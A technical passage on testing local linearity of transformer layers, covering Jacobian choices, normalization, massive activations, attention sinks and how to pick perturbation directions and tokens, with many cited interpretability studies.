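Rescaling affects how a tester should read that Jacobian. With a gain of 0.006, an outlier dimension has almost no direct effect on the block, so it looks unimportant. It influences the block through the term −ĥĥᵀ, which spreads a change in the outlier over all the other entries. A Jacobian computed with the normalization scale frozen lacks this term and so misses that influence.

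### What LayerNorm changes

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides, so it amounts to RMSNorm applied to the centred vector, as Jaca and colleagues note. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean, and let ẑ be the centred vector divided by its length. Without the gain and bias, the Jacobian is

J = (1/σ)(C − ẑẑᵀ)

In LayerNorm, a change along the centred vector has no first-order effect, just as a change along h has none in RMSNorm. Adding the same number of any size to every entry also has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it.

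The massive activations also affect the ordinary entries through the mean. In the example, they add up to 1,050, which puts the mean at 0.256. LayerNorm therefore lowers every ordinary entry by 0.256, about half its typical size, before dividing. Deleting both massive activations would undo this shift as well as the division. If the two had the same sign, the shift would be 0.99, twice the typical size of an ordinary entry. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the massive activations don't change the ratios between the ordinary entries.

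Subtracting the mean is exactly linear, so it adds no error to the linear model. The error comes from the division, which is nearly the same in both kinds of normalization. In the example, σ and the root-mean-square are both 46.4 to three figures. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B, which uses RMSNorm, with Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm. In both models, the massive activations stayed large after normalization and the ordinary entries became almost zero.

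### The route through attention

So far the massive activations have affected only their own token. They reach the later tokens through the spike token's key.

After normalization, the spike token in the example has one entry of 55.1, one of −32.5, and 4,094 others with a typical size of 0.011. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe such a vector as bounded, sparse and nearly constant. It is bounded because no entry can exceed √d, here 64, however large the massive activation was. It is nearly constant because the two large entries keep the same ratio in every text. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spike tokens differ before the block that creates the massive activations and point in almost the same direction after it.

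A head computes the key by multiplying this vector by its key matrix. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows of that matrix for the two large dimensions, with the gain included and positional encoding left out, the key is

k ≈ 55.1 w₁ − 32.5 w₂

This key is nearly the same for every text. The gain mostly rescales the entries that already dominate the vector, so the vector's direction stays much the same across inputs, although Shi and colleagues point out that the gain could in principle change that direction.

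A constant key becomes an attention sink in heads whose queries lie closer to it than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Heads without this alignment attend according to content. In LLaMA2-7B, the attention scores averaged over heads are slightly positive for the spike tokens and negative for many other tokens, so softmax gives the spike tokens most of the attention weight.

Qiu and colleagues see attention sinks as another case of rescaling. A sink that takes 0.95 of the attention leaves 0.05 for everything else. Because the sink's own value vector is usually small, the head's output is mostly the other tokens' values, scaled down by a factor of twenty. Softmax plays the same role here as division by the root-mean-square in RMSNorm.

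Softmax also saturates. If a sink has weight p, the derivative of p with respect to the sink's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The table shows what happens when the sink's score drops and the other scores stay the same.

| Drop in the sink's score | True weight on the sink | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
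| 10 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

After a drop of 5, the other tokens' combined attention rises from 0.05 to 0.89, nearly 18 times its original value. The linear model predicts about six times the original value. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the predicted change, the departure scale is a drop of about 0.2.

Shrinking the massive activations affects attention first through normalization and then through softmax. Suppose the massive activations raise the sink's score by 10, and ignore the ordinary part's effect on the key. Removing 90 per cent of them lowers the score by only 0.06, because the normalized values hardly change, and the sink keeps 0.947 of the attention. Removing 99 per cent lowers the score by 3.2 and leaves the sink with 0.44 of the attention. Removing them completely lowers the score by the full 10 and leaves the sink with 0.001. For complete removal, the linear model based on the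 Jacobian at the starting point predicts a drop in score of only about 0.001 and no visible change in attention, so in this example it fails to predict the sink's collapse.

The figure of 0.95 is an illustration, and many heads are less concentrated than that. Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly a 1.5-billion-parameter model spread its attention, expressed as entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy. This fraction ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across heads and layers, which is too even for a sink to hold 0.95 of the weight in a long text. In a less saturated head, the linear model can overestimate the change. If the sink has 0.6 of the attention, the linear model predicts that a drop of 5 will leave an impossible weight of −0.6, while the true weight is 0.01. A tester therefore can't correct for softmax by assuming that the linear model always underestimates the change.

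The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and softmax has no effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that the attention block then applies a fixed matrix to the token's normalized vector. If a tester perturbs the first token and records only the response at that token, normalization is the only nonlinear part of the attention block. The effect on the sink appears only in the responses of later tokens.

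Researchers disagree about how far attention sinks depend on massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that massive activations are not the main cause. It reports that removing the sink token's value vector can bring attention sinks back even after the massive activations are gone. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which they replaced RMSNorm with a function that transforms each entry independently of the others. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with a sink rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

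These results show that a model can form attention sinks in other ways. They are weaker evidence about a trained model that already gets its constant key from massive activations. Shrinking the massive activations by several fractions and recording the attention weights each time would test such a model directly.

### What the skip connection carries past the block

Normalization removes a change along h from the block's input, but the skip connection still carries that change forward, as Jaca and colleagues point out.

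Suppose a tester shortens the spike token's whole vector by 5.5 per cent. The attention block's output does not change at all, because normalization gives it the same input as before. The feed-forward block's output barely changes, because attention adds only a small vector before it. The layer's output still changes by a vector of length 163, which is 5.5 per cent of h, and the skip connection carries almost all of that change.

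Chen, Lin and Yao's gradient measurements show a similar imbalance. The gradient at the first token grew enormously inside the attention block, but RMSNorm then shrank it, and in most layers the total gradient had about the same norm after the block as before it. The skip connection can therefore account for most of a layer's Jacobian at a spike token, even when gradients inside the block are very large.

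The hidden change can matter in later layers. In the middle layers, every block receives nearly the same normalized input as before, and so does the late block that cancels the massive activations. That block would write about −2,557 into a dimension that now holds 2,416, leaving −141 where ordinary values are around 0.5. Natural variation of the same size doesn't seem to leave such a residue, since the massive activations do disappear near the end of the network. Natural variation probably comes with small differences in direction, such as the 5.8 per cent growth of the normalized ordinary part, and the cancelling block can respond to them. Shortening the whole vector removes these differences, so a perturbation that has no effect on the blocks of one layer may still have a large effect some thirty layers later.

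## Choosing which Jacobian to compute

"The Jacobian of a layer" can refer to several matrices. The matrix may cover a whole text or a single token, and it may be computed at one input or averaged over many. One well-known version is not a derivative. Two testers can perturb the same layer at the same input and report different errors because they computed different Jacobians.

### Own-token and cross-token Jacobians

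A layer receives a d-dimensional vector for each of the n tokens in a text and returns n new ones. The full Jacobian treats all n input vectors as variables, so it has nd rows and nd columns. For 1,000 tokens and d = 4,096, that is about 17 trillion entries, or 67 terabytes in 32-bit precision. Jaca and colleagues judged a full-sequence Jacobian too large to compute and store, so they computed Jacobians one block at a time.

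The full Jacobian divides into d × d matrices, one for each pair of an input token s and an output token t. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, define them as

Jₛₜ = ∂cₜ / ∂hₛ

where cₜ is what the layer's two blocks add to the stream at token t. This definition leaves out the skip connection, so it describes the block response directly. Jₛₜ is zero when s comes after t, because a token cannot attend to later ones.

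When s and t are the same token, Jₛₜ is the own-token Jacobian. It holds the other tokens' vectors fixed, but they still take part in the computation. When s comes before t, Jₛₜ is a cross-token Jacobian. A perturbation of a spike token reaches later tokens only through the cross-token Jacobians.

The own-token Jacobian also depends on the rest of the text. In one attention head, let vₛ be the value of token s and αₜₛ the attention weight that token t gives it. A small change in hₜ changes the head's output at t by

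αₜₜ dvₜ + Σₛ vₛ dαₜₛ

The first term comes from the change in the token's own value. The second comes from the change in the attention weights, which shift because the token's query and key have changed. *Echo* (2026) derives the part that is due to the query q:

∂o/∂q = (1/√m) Vᵀ (diag(α) − ααᵀ) K

In this equation, o is the head's output, m is the length of the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and α is the vector of attention weights. The matrix in brackets approaches zero as a sink's attention weight approaches 1, and is exactly zero when there is only one token.

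### Running a layer on one token

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from WikiText. They ran each passage through the model and recorded the last token's vector as it entered each layer. They then passed that vector alone through a copy of the layer, as if the text had only one token.

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows what happens to a tiny perturbation over many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts summarized each product by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a perturbation survives:

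effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The σᵢ are the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank for all layers together was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so training must cause most of the collapse in rank.

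In the one-token setup, softmax over a single score always gives 1, so the attention weight is constant and the second term above disappears. The first term gets a weight of 1, whatever the token's attention weight on itself was in the real text. If a sink takes 0.95 of a head's attention, the token's weight on itself is at most 0.05, so the one-token Jacobian makes the first term at least twenty times too large.

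Attention also adds a different vector to the stream, because the token's own value replaces a mixture of all the tokens' values. The derivative of the feed-forward block is therefore taken at a point the model did not reach when it processed the passage. There is no spike token to attend to, so the results cannot show how a sink affects the response of ordinary tokens.

These problems limit any conclusion about attention's contribution and make the exact effective ranks uncertain. Fernando and Guitchounts also treat the collapse as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from embedding to output, which goes too far because in a real text the last token's final vector also depends on the embeddings of all earlier tokens.

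Multiplying own-token Jacobians is valid in itself. A token can affect only itself and later tokens, so its embedding influences its own final vector only through that token's position in each layer. If the Jacobians were computed in the full text, their product would be the exact derivative of the final vector with respect to the embedding.

The comparison between trained and untrained OLMo is much safer. Fernando and Guitchounts used the same one-token setup for both, so the setup alone cannot explain the fall from 326 to 42, although the fall might be larger or smaller in real texts. The one-token setup is also exact for the first token of a text, which has no other tokens to attend to. A tester can therefore run a layer on a spike token in that position without the rest of the text, if only the response at that token matters.

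The blocks' share of the Jacobian, which fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth in Llama, is uncertain for the same reason, but it is still a useful warning about tests that include the skip connection. For perturbations in random directions, this share is the typical size of the block response relative to the layer's whole change. At a share of 0.518, a linear model whose error is 50 per cent of the block response has an error of only 26 per cent of the whole change, so including the skip connection roughly halves the model's relative error.

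None of these measurements tests linearity. They describe derivatives, and Fernando and Guitchounts did not compare the derivatives with the effects of finite perturbations.

### What averaging hides

Fernando and Guitchounts computed eigenvalues from the mean of each layer's 1,000 Jacobians. Averaging can destroy structure that every Jacobian has or create structure that none of them has. For example, half the inputs might have the Jacobian diag(1, 0) and the other half diag(0, 1), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is otherwise zero. Each Jacobian transmits one direction and blocks the other, but their mean, diag(½, ½), transmits both. If the two Jacobians are instead diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), each transmits both directions, but their mean, diag(1, 0), blocks the second.

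The effective rank of a mean can therefore be higher or lower than that of every matrix being averaged. This may affect the figure of 6.7. In a separate experiment where Fernando and Guitchounts modified Llama's mean Jacobians, the product of the unmodified ones had an effective rank of 7.1. This is so close to 6.7 that the earlier figure probably also describes a product of means.

They also report that about 98 per cent of the mean Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. The percentage alone is not a sign of learned structure. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99 per cent of its eigenvalues are complex too.

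In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared individual Jacobians with their mean in four language models. They computed 768 exact Jacobians per model on real texts, each from a token's vector in the middle layer to the next token's vector in the last layer. In two-dimensional projections, the mean's singular values differed clearly from those of the individual matrices. They write that "an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." Their Jacobians span half the network, so single-layer Jacobians may vary less.

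In a test of linearity, a mean Jacobian adds a relative error that does not shrink with the perturbation. Suppose the derivative in some direction is 0.8 at half the inputs and 1.2 at the other half. The mean is 1.0, so the error is 20 per cent of the prediction at every input, even if the layer is perfectly linear around each one.

A mean Jacobian can be the right choice for other questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find which words a vector in the middle of the network generally makes a model more likely to produce. The paper averages Jacobians over tokens and 1,000 texts to remove effects specific to one context, and calls the resulting tool the Jacobian lens.

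*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) justifies this average with a theorem that the mean Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the outputs if the inputs are normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues object that massive activations make the inputs far from normal. Yan and colleagues recognize this source of bias and derive a formula for it.

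Suppose one token in a thousand is a spike token with a value of 2,557 in some dimension, while the other tokens have values near zero there, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The spike tokens account for 99.999 per cent of the variance in that dimension, so they almost completely determine the least-squares slope. But they contribute only 0.1 per cent of the matrices averaged to get the mean Jacobian, which therefore mostly describes ordinary tokens.

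Averaging spike tokens and ordinary tokens separately is therefore safer. Ostrow and colleagues left out the first 16 tokens of each text when they fitted their lenses, because these contain attention sinks. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first few tokens and found no meaningful improvement. Only a few of the 128 tokens in each text are spike tokens, so this result is unsurprising, and it does not show that spike tokens have ordinary Jacobians.

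Averaging over tokens also hides which pairs of tokens matter. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. When they averaged over only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest Jacobians, the lens was better at finding the intermediate concepts they were looking for.

### The detached Jacobian

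*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) proposes a matrix, the "detached" Jacobian, that reproduces a model's output almost perfectly. In many current models, each operation can be written as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. The detached Jacobian holds A fixed at its value for one particular input and differentiates only the remaining x.

This means dividing by a fixed number in RMSNorm, holding the attention weights constant so that only the values vary, and holding the gate SiLU(W₁x) in the feed-forward block constant so that only W₂x varies. For models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, Golden multiplied each input embedding by its detached Jacobian and added up the results. The sum matched the model's final output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The same calculation with ordinary Jacobians gave a result far from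 the output.

This result does not show that the model is linear, or that the ordinary derivative predicts small changes poorly. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 3, freezing one of the two factors gives the linear function 3x, which returns the correct value of 9. The derivative is 6, and multiplying it by x gives 18 instead of 9. But if x rises to 3.1, the true value is 9.61. The derivative predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, while the frozen function predicts 9.3.

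The same thing happens in RMSNorm. Without the gain, the detached Jacobian is (√d/‖h‖) I, and multiplying it by h gives the layer's output. It therefore predicts that lengthening h makes the output grow. In fact the output stays the same, as the true Jacobian correctly predicts, since multiplying it by h gives zero.

Matching the output at a single point is also a weak requirement. For one token with d = 4,096, it imposes 4,096 equations on a matrix with 16.8 million entries, so many matrices satisfy it. In the feed-forward block, for instance, freezing W₂x and the sigmoid factor inside SiLU and letting W₁x vary instead would give a different matrix with exactly the same output.

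Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed. The first version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, but the later version calls the model "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate. Golden adds that the neighbourhood of an input matters less in a language model, because real inputs are always embeddings of tokens. This is reasonable for the embeddings, but it doesn't apply to steering or activation editing, which move the residual stream to vectors that may not come from any text.

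In the earlier example of a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, neither Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of removing the massive activations. The normalized ordinary part grows about 93-fold, but the true derivative predicts a doubling, and the detached Jacobian predicts no change because it keeps the divisor fixed at 46.4. When the massive activations shrink by only one standard deviation, the true derivative is nearly right, while the detached Jacobian still predicts no change.

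A test that only deleted the massive activations and checked the largest entry would favour the wrong matrix. Deletion sets that entry's normalized value to zero, which the detached Jacobian predicts correctly and the true derivative does not. But for a change of one standard deviation, the detached Jacobian predicts a fall from 55.1 to 52.1, while the actual value stays at 55.1.

Fernando and Guitchounts point out that detached Jacobians cannot measure sensitivity to perturbations, but they still cite Golden's finding of very low rank in Llama 3.2 3B as strong evidence that the collapse in their own results is real. The agreement gives some support to their claim because Golden used whole texts, so the one-token setup is probably not the only cause of the low rank. It can't confirm the value of 6.7, since the two kinds of matrix measure different things.

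A Jacobian with frozen attention weights can still be useful if the tester also holds those weights at their original values during the perturbed run, because it is then the true derivative of the modified layer. Comparing the errors with and without freezing shows how much of the nonlinearity comes from changes in attention. Gurnee and colleagues used such a Jacobian to separate the information attention moves between tokens from which tokens it attends to. Their lens gave fairly similar results with and without freezing, but they tested how well it found concepts, not how well it predicted a layer's response.

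### Jacobian-vector products

Testing linearity requires the Jacobian-vector product Jδ for each chosen perturbation δ, but not the full matrix J. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes Jδ by carrying a derivative along with every number in the forward pass. When one token in a 1,000-token text is perturbed, a single pass gives the first-order change at every token. This result has about 4 million numbers, compared with 17 trillion in the full Jacobian. Subtracting δ at the perturbed token leaves the predicted block response.

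Reverse-mode differentiation, which is used in training, computes uᵀJ for a chosen output direction u. Gurnee and colleagues built their matrices this way, with one backward pass per output dimension. That takes 4,096 passes when d = 4,096, whereas testing 100 perturbations with forward mode takes 100 passes.

These products can also replace the full matrix in some of the measurements above. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of J. A tester could therefore estimate the blocks' share of the Jacobian in real texts, without the one-token setup. Multiplying alternately by J and its transpose gives the largest singular values. Golden used one such method, Lanczos iteration, to find the top 16 singular vectors of the detached Jacobians for texts of up to 100 tokens.

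Where forward mode is not available, a finite difference gives nearly the same answer:

Jv ≈ [F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε

Massive activations make rounding a serious problem here. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 2,557 are spaced 16 apart, so a change of less than 8 in a massive activation can vanish. In 32-bit precision, the spacing is about 0.0002. Fernando and Guitchounts used 32-bit precision for their Jacobians, as did Ostrow and colleagues.

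Computing the product both ways for a few directions is a useful check. The difference should shrink as ε gets smaller, until rounding error dominates. If it levels off well above the rounding error, the code has probably frozen a component, averaged over inputs or left out part of the text.

### Which Jacobian suits which question

The default Jacobian for testing a local linear model should be the true derivative at the tested input, computed with the full text as context and without the skip connection. Answering other questions requires a different matrix.

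| Question | Suitable Jacobian |
|---|---|
| How well does a linear model predict a token's response to its own perturbation? | Own-token Jacobian in the full text |
| How does perturbing a spike token affect later tokens? | Cross-token Jacobians from the spike token |
| How does the layer change the first token of a text? | Jacobian of the layer run on that token alone |
| Which directions have similar effects in many texts? | Mean Jacobian, with spike tokens averaged separately |
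| How would the layer respond if its attention weights could not change? | Jacobian with frozen attention weights, tested on a layer with the same weights frozen |
| How can one divide an existing output among the input tokens? | Detached Jacobian, although the division depends on what it freezes |

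## Choosing the layers, tokens and directions to test

Even with the right Jacobian, a test's result depends on which layer and token the tester perturbs, and in which direction. The simplest method adds random noise, scaled to a fixed fraction of each vector's length, to every token at every layer. In a model with massive activations, this can miss the values that matter most.

### Why random directions miss the sensitive values

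The spike token in the LLaMA2-7B example has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, an ordinary part of length 32 and a total length of 2,968. A random perturbation with 10 per cent of the total length, or 297, changes each of the 4,096 entries by about 297/√4,096, or 4.6.

Noise of 4.6 per entry is 0.2 per cent of the largest massive activation's value and 0.03 of the standard deviation that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured for it across texts. For a median-sized entry, it is about 15 standard deviations. The whole perturbation is about nine times as long as the ordinary part of the activation vector. The noise is therefore far too weak to test the massive activations, but it overwhelms everything else at that token.

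Changing the amount of noise doesn't solve the problem. The noise would need a length of about 9,000, three times that of the whole vector, to move the largest massive activation by one standard deviation. Noise a tenth as long as the ordinary part is reasonable for the ordinary entries, but it changes the massive activation by only 0.05.

The layer can still appear to pass if the test directions are random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a typical cosine of 0.016. For a perpendicular perturbation of 10 per cent of the vector's length, the linear model of RMSNorm is wrong by only 5 per cent. A tester with a tolerance of 10 per cent would conclude that normalization is linear at the spike token, even though the test hardly changed either massive activation.

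Random directions can also miss effects unrelated to massive activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. At the last token, they shifted the output of one attention block towards its value for the original wording. This corrected 16 of 37 wrong answers, while random shifts of matched size corrected none in 148 attempts. The experiment measured answers rather than linearity, but it shows that random shifts can miss an effect that a targeted shift of the same size produces.

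### Directions worth testing

A test needs several kinds of direction, because each can reveal a nonlinearity that the others miss.

| Direction | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Each massive dimension alone | The effect of changing the ratio between massive activations, which changes the spike token's key |
| The massive dimensions together, in their usual ratio | The effect of their natural variation and, with larger steps, of deleting them |
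| The ordinary part alone | The effect of what varies between texts at a spike token |
| Differences between real activations | The effect of changes that real texts produce |
| Leading singular vectors of the Jacobian | The response where the derivative is largest |
| Random directions | A baseline for the other results |

Raising one massive dimension by one standard deviation, from 2,557 to 2,698, while the other stays fixed changes the block's input about forty times as much as scaling both up by 5.5 per cent, although it is less realistic. The single change moves the two large entries after normalization from 55.1 and −32.5 to 55.9 and −31.2. Scaling both leaves these entries the same and slightly shrinks the normalized ordinary part.

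When only the ordinary part is perturbed, normalization adds almost no error. Even deleting the whole ordinary part would shorten the spike token's vector by only 0.006 per cent, so RMSNorm's divisor hardly changes. Any substantial nonlinearity along this direction must come from the attention weights or the feed-forward block.

#### Differences between real activations

One way to make a realistic perturbation is to move an activation x towards another real activation y. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out that this also removes part of x, because the step is along y − x. They found that the model's predictions changed less when they instead moved x along the difference between two other real activations, which does not involve x.

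After they removed this flaw, differences between real activations had about the same average effect as differences between random vectors with the covariance of real activations. Both had a larger effect than plain random directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards real activations than to movement in random directions, but some of this extra sensitivity may come from subtracting the original activation.

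The flaw is much worse at a spike token. Moving a spike token's vector towards an ordinary token's is almost the same as deleting its massive activations, because these make up nearly all of the difference between the two vectors. A tester should therefore take differences between two spike tokens or two ordinary tokens, and test paths from one kind to the other separately.

Matching the covariance has a similar problem. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a spike token like the one in the example. The largest massive dimension then has a standard deviation of about 81 over all tokens, although its real values are close to either 0 or 2,557. Random vectors with this covariance would have about 90 per cent of their average squared length in the two massive dimensions. The test therefore needs separate covariances for spike tokens and ordinary tokens.

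Paths between real activations are also useful because the response can be flat at both ends and change sharply in between. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with points on a straight line between its values in two prompts. They measured how far the final layer's output moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output for dissimilar prompts hardly changed near either end but jumped in the middle, while for similar prompts it changed almost steadily. A Jacobian computed at either end would not predict the jump.

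The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, except in Gemma. They involve almost the whole network, so a single layer's response may be much smoother. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was already less sharp when the path started after the seventh layer. A tester should therefore measure the layer's own response at several points along the path.

#### Singular vectors

The leading right singular vector of a Jacobian is the direction in which a tiny perturbation changes the output most. Skifstad and colleagues found that a few large singular values dominated the layer Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B, and that the singular values had similar profiles at different inputs. A few directions can therefore account for much of a layer's first-order response.

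*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that a linear approximation holds over shorter distances along directions with large singular values. In a small fully connected network trained to recognize MNIST handwritten digits, the linear prediction for the next-to-last layer kept a cosine of at least 0.95 with the true output up to a distance of about 0.4 along these directions and about 1.2 along directions with small singular values.

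This threefold difference is a reason to test the leading singular vectors, but the distances do not carry over to a transformer. Their unit is unclear because the paper elsewhere multiplies its directions by 56. The comparison also seems to use the whole output instead of the change in output. If so, a direction that barely changes the output would pass the test easily, much as a layer does when a test includes the skip connection.

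Singular vectors also miss the direction of h at spike tokens. RMSNorm's Jacobian removes any change along h, so every direction in which the attention block has a nonzero singular value is perpendicular to h. In the example, h points within one degree of the direction that changes both massive activations together. A tester who used only the leading singular vectors would never try that direction, even though the linear model fails badly along it for large steps.

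### Layers that create massive activations

A layer's nonlinearity also depends on whether it creates massive activations, carries them forward or cancels them. Early feed-forward blocks create them, and the linear error of these blocks is easy to derive.

In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU returns its input almost unchanged when these blocks process a spike token. Each output entry is then a sum of products of two linear functions of the normalized input x. Such a sum is a quadratic form xᵀSₖx, where the weights determine the symmetric matrix Sₖ. In the dimensions that receive massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the others, so the output is approximately

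FFN(x)ₖ ≈ λ(s · x)²

where s is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1. (The next line of the published derivation rewrites this in terms of a cosine and omits the square.) The massive dimensions have almost the same s, which explains why their values appear together and in a nearly fixed ratio.

The derivative of λ(s · x)² with respect to s · x is 2λ(s · x). If a perturbation changes s · x by a fraction f, the output changes by a fraction 2f + f², while the linear model predicts 2f.

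| Change in s · x | True change in output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | +21% | +20% |
| +50% | +125% | +100% |
| +100% | +300% | +200% |
| −50% | −75% | −100% |
| −100% | −100% | −200% |

When s · x changes by a fraction f, the linear model's error is f/2 of the change it predicts, so a tolerance of 10 per cent gives a departure scale of 20 per cent of s · x. Removing the whole component along s prevents a massive activation of 2,557 from forming, but the linear model predicts a value of −2,557.

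With even a 10 per cent increase, one dimension can dominate the error in the layer's output. Its error is 1 per cent of 2,557, or about 26, which is nearly the length of the whole ordinary part. The tester should therefore report errors in the massive dimensions separately from those in the rest of the output.

#### When an ordinary token becomes a spike token

At an ordinary token, s · x and the slope are both close to zero, so the linear model can't predict that a large enough push along s will create a massive activation.

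Suppose a spike token has a cosine of 0.5 with s, so s · x is 32 when d = 4,096. With λ = 2.5, the block writes 2,560. An ordinary token of length 32 with a cosine of 0.01 gets a value of only 1.0. If we ignore the learned gain, adding a vector of length 18 along s to the ordinary token raises its cosine to 0.5 and creates a massive activation of 2,560. The linear model predicts about 117, and it would predict no change if the cosine had started at zero. A random perturbation of the same length would typically leave the value below 5.

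Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Spike* that small input changes can cause such a switch in models that process both images and text. In ten of the 25 models they studied, some image tokens acquired massive activations. They called the direction that triggers these activations the trigger direction. In nine of the ten models, 99 per cent of the other image tokens had a cosine below 0.05 with it. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range could create or remove massive activations in nine of the ten models.

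The attack's pixel changes were designed to target the trigger direction, so the attack alone does not show how often massive activations appear or disappear by chance. But common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, also created massive activations in 3,152 cases and removed them in 476. Removing the trigger component from the feed-forward block's input eliminated massive activations on clean images in six models and reduced them in the other four, while removing a random direction did not change their frequency.

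Repetition in a text can also turn later tokens into something close to spike tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated tokens can acquire vectors as long as the first token's, and that a small set of neurons produces the extra length in both cases. A text that repeats one word many times is therefore a simple natural test of whether a linear model can predict this increase in length.

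#### How general the quadratic formula is

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested six models and found that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged only in LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.23. This casts doubt on the derivation of the formula, but less on the quadratic growth itself, because they also proved that when one entry of the block's input becomes large enough, the output grows as the square of that entry. This happens because SiLU passes large positive values almost unchanged and blocks large negative ones.

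Their check also covers all of the block's hidden units, although only a few matter for massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single unit accounts for almost all of the quadratic term. When Ngnawé and colleagues searched for the trigger direction with SiLU left in place, the direction they found had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the eigenvector in every model they checked. The direction s is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages in the table. The sign of s needs checking, because the quadratic formula gives the same output for x and −x, while the real block generally does not.

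Another experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that the sign of an activation can matter. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one entry of the creating block's input is normally about 8.8 at the first token. They replaced it with a range of values and measured the share of attention the first token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for values down to −2.5 but fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. A linear model at the normal value would predict almost no change. Setting the entry to zero would also have missed the drop, so a test should include values of the opposite sign.

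The direction s applies to the block's input after the learned gain, so a tester has to multiply each entry of s by the corresponding gain to get the matching direction in the residual stream. This correction can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues found that, in the layer of Qwen3-4B that creates massive activations, the first token's normalized vector is unusually concentrated in dimensions with large gains.

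In an ordinary transformer, a test should cover at least the layer that creates the very large activations, one middle layer, and the layer that cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found strong quadratic amplification in both the creating and cancelling blocks, but not in the blocks between. A good fit in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a local linear model will fit the layers near either end.

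### Which tokens to report separately

The linear model can fail for different reasons on spike tokens, tokens that attend strongly to them, and other tokens, so the results for each group should be reported separately.

At a spike token, the main influence is normalization, which shrinks perturbations of the ordinary-sized activations. At a later token that attends strongly to the spike token, a perturbation changes the query and can change the attention weight on the spike token, which lies on the saturated part of the softmax curve. Tokens that attend little to the spike token don't have this source of error, although their other attention weights can still change.

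Nearly every later token attends at least slightly to a spike token in some heads, so the tester needs to set a cutoff in advance, such as a minimum share of attention averaged over the layer's heads. Separate results for each head would be more informative where only a few heads have strong sinks.

A single average over all tokens can hide either kind of failure. In a text of 1,000 tokens with two spike tokens, an equally weighted average gives the spike tokens 0.2 per cent of the weight. If the ordinary tokens have length 32 and every perturbation is 10 per cent of its token's length, weighting by the squared length of the perturbation gives the spike tokens about 95 per cent. The choice of average could therefore determine whether a layer looks linear.

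Tokens can also change groups as they pass through the network. In most of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, image tokens that later acquired massive activations first gave 51 to 79 per cent of their attention to the text's spike token. When the researchers blocked this attention, the image tokens' massive activations did not appear in at least three quarters of the images for nearly every model. The tester should therefore assign tokens to groups separately at each layer.

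The perturbation can also change which group a token belongs to. In three of the image models, when an image had a massive activation both before and after corruption, the activation moved to a different token in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The tester should check for new spike tokens after every perturbation and report any runs that have them separately, because one new massive activation can outweigh all the other responses in an average.

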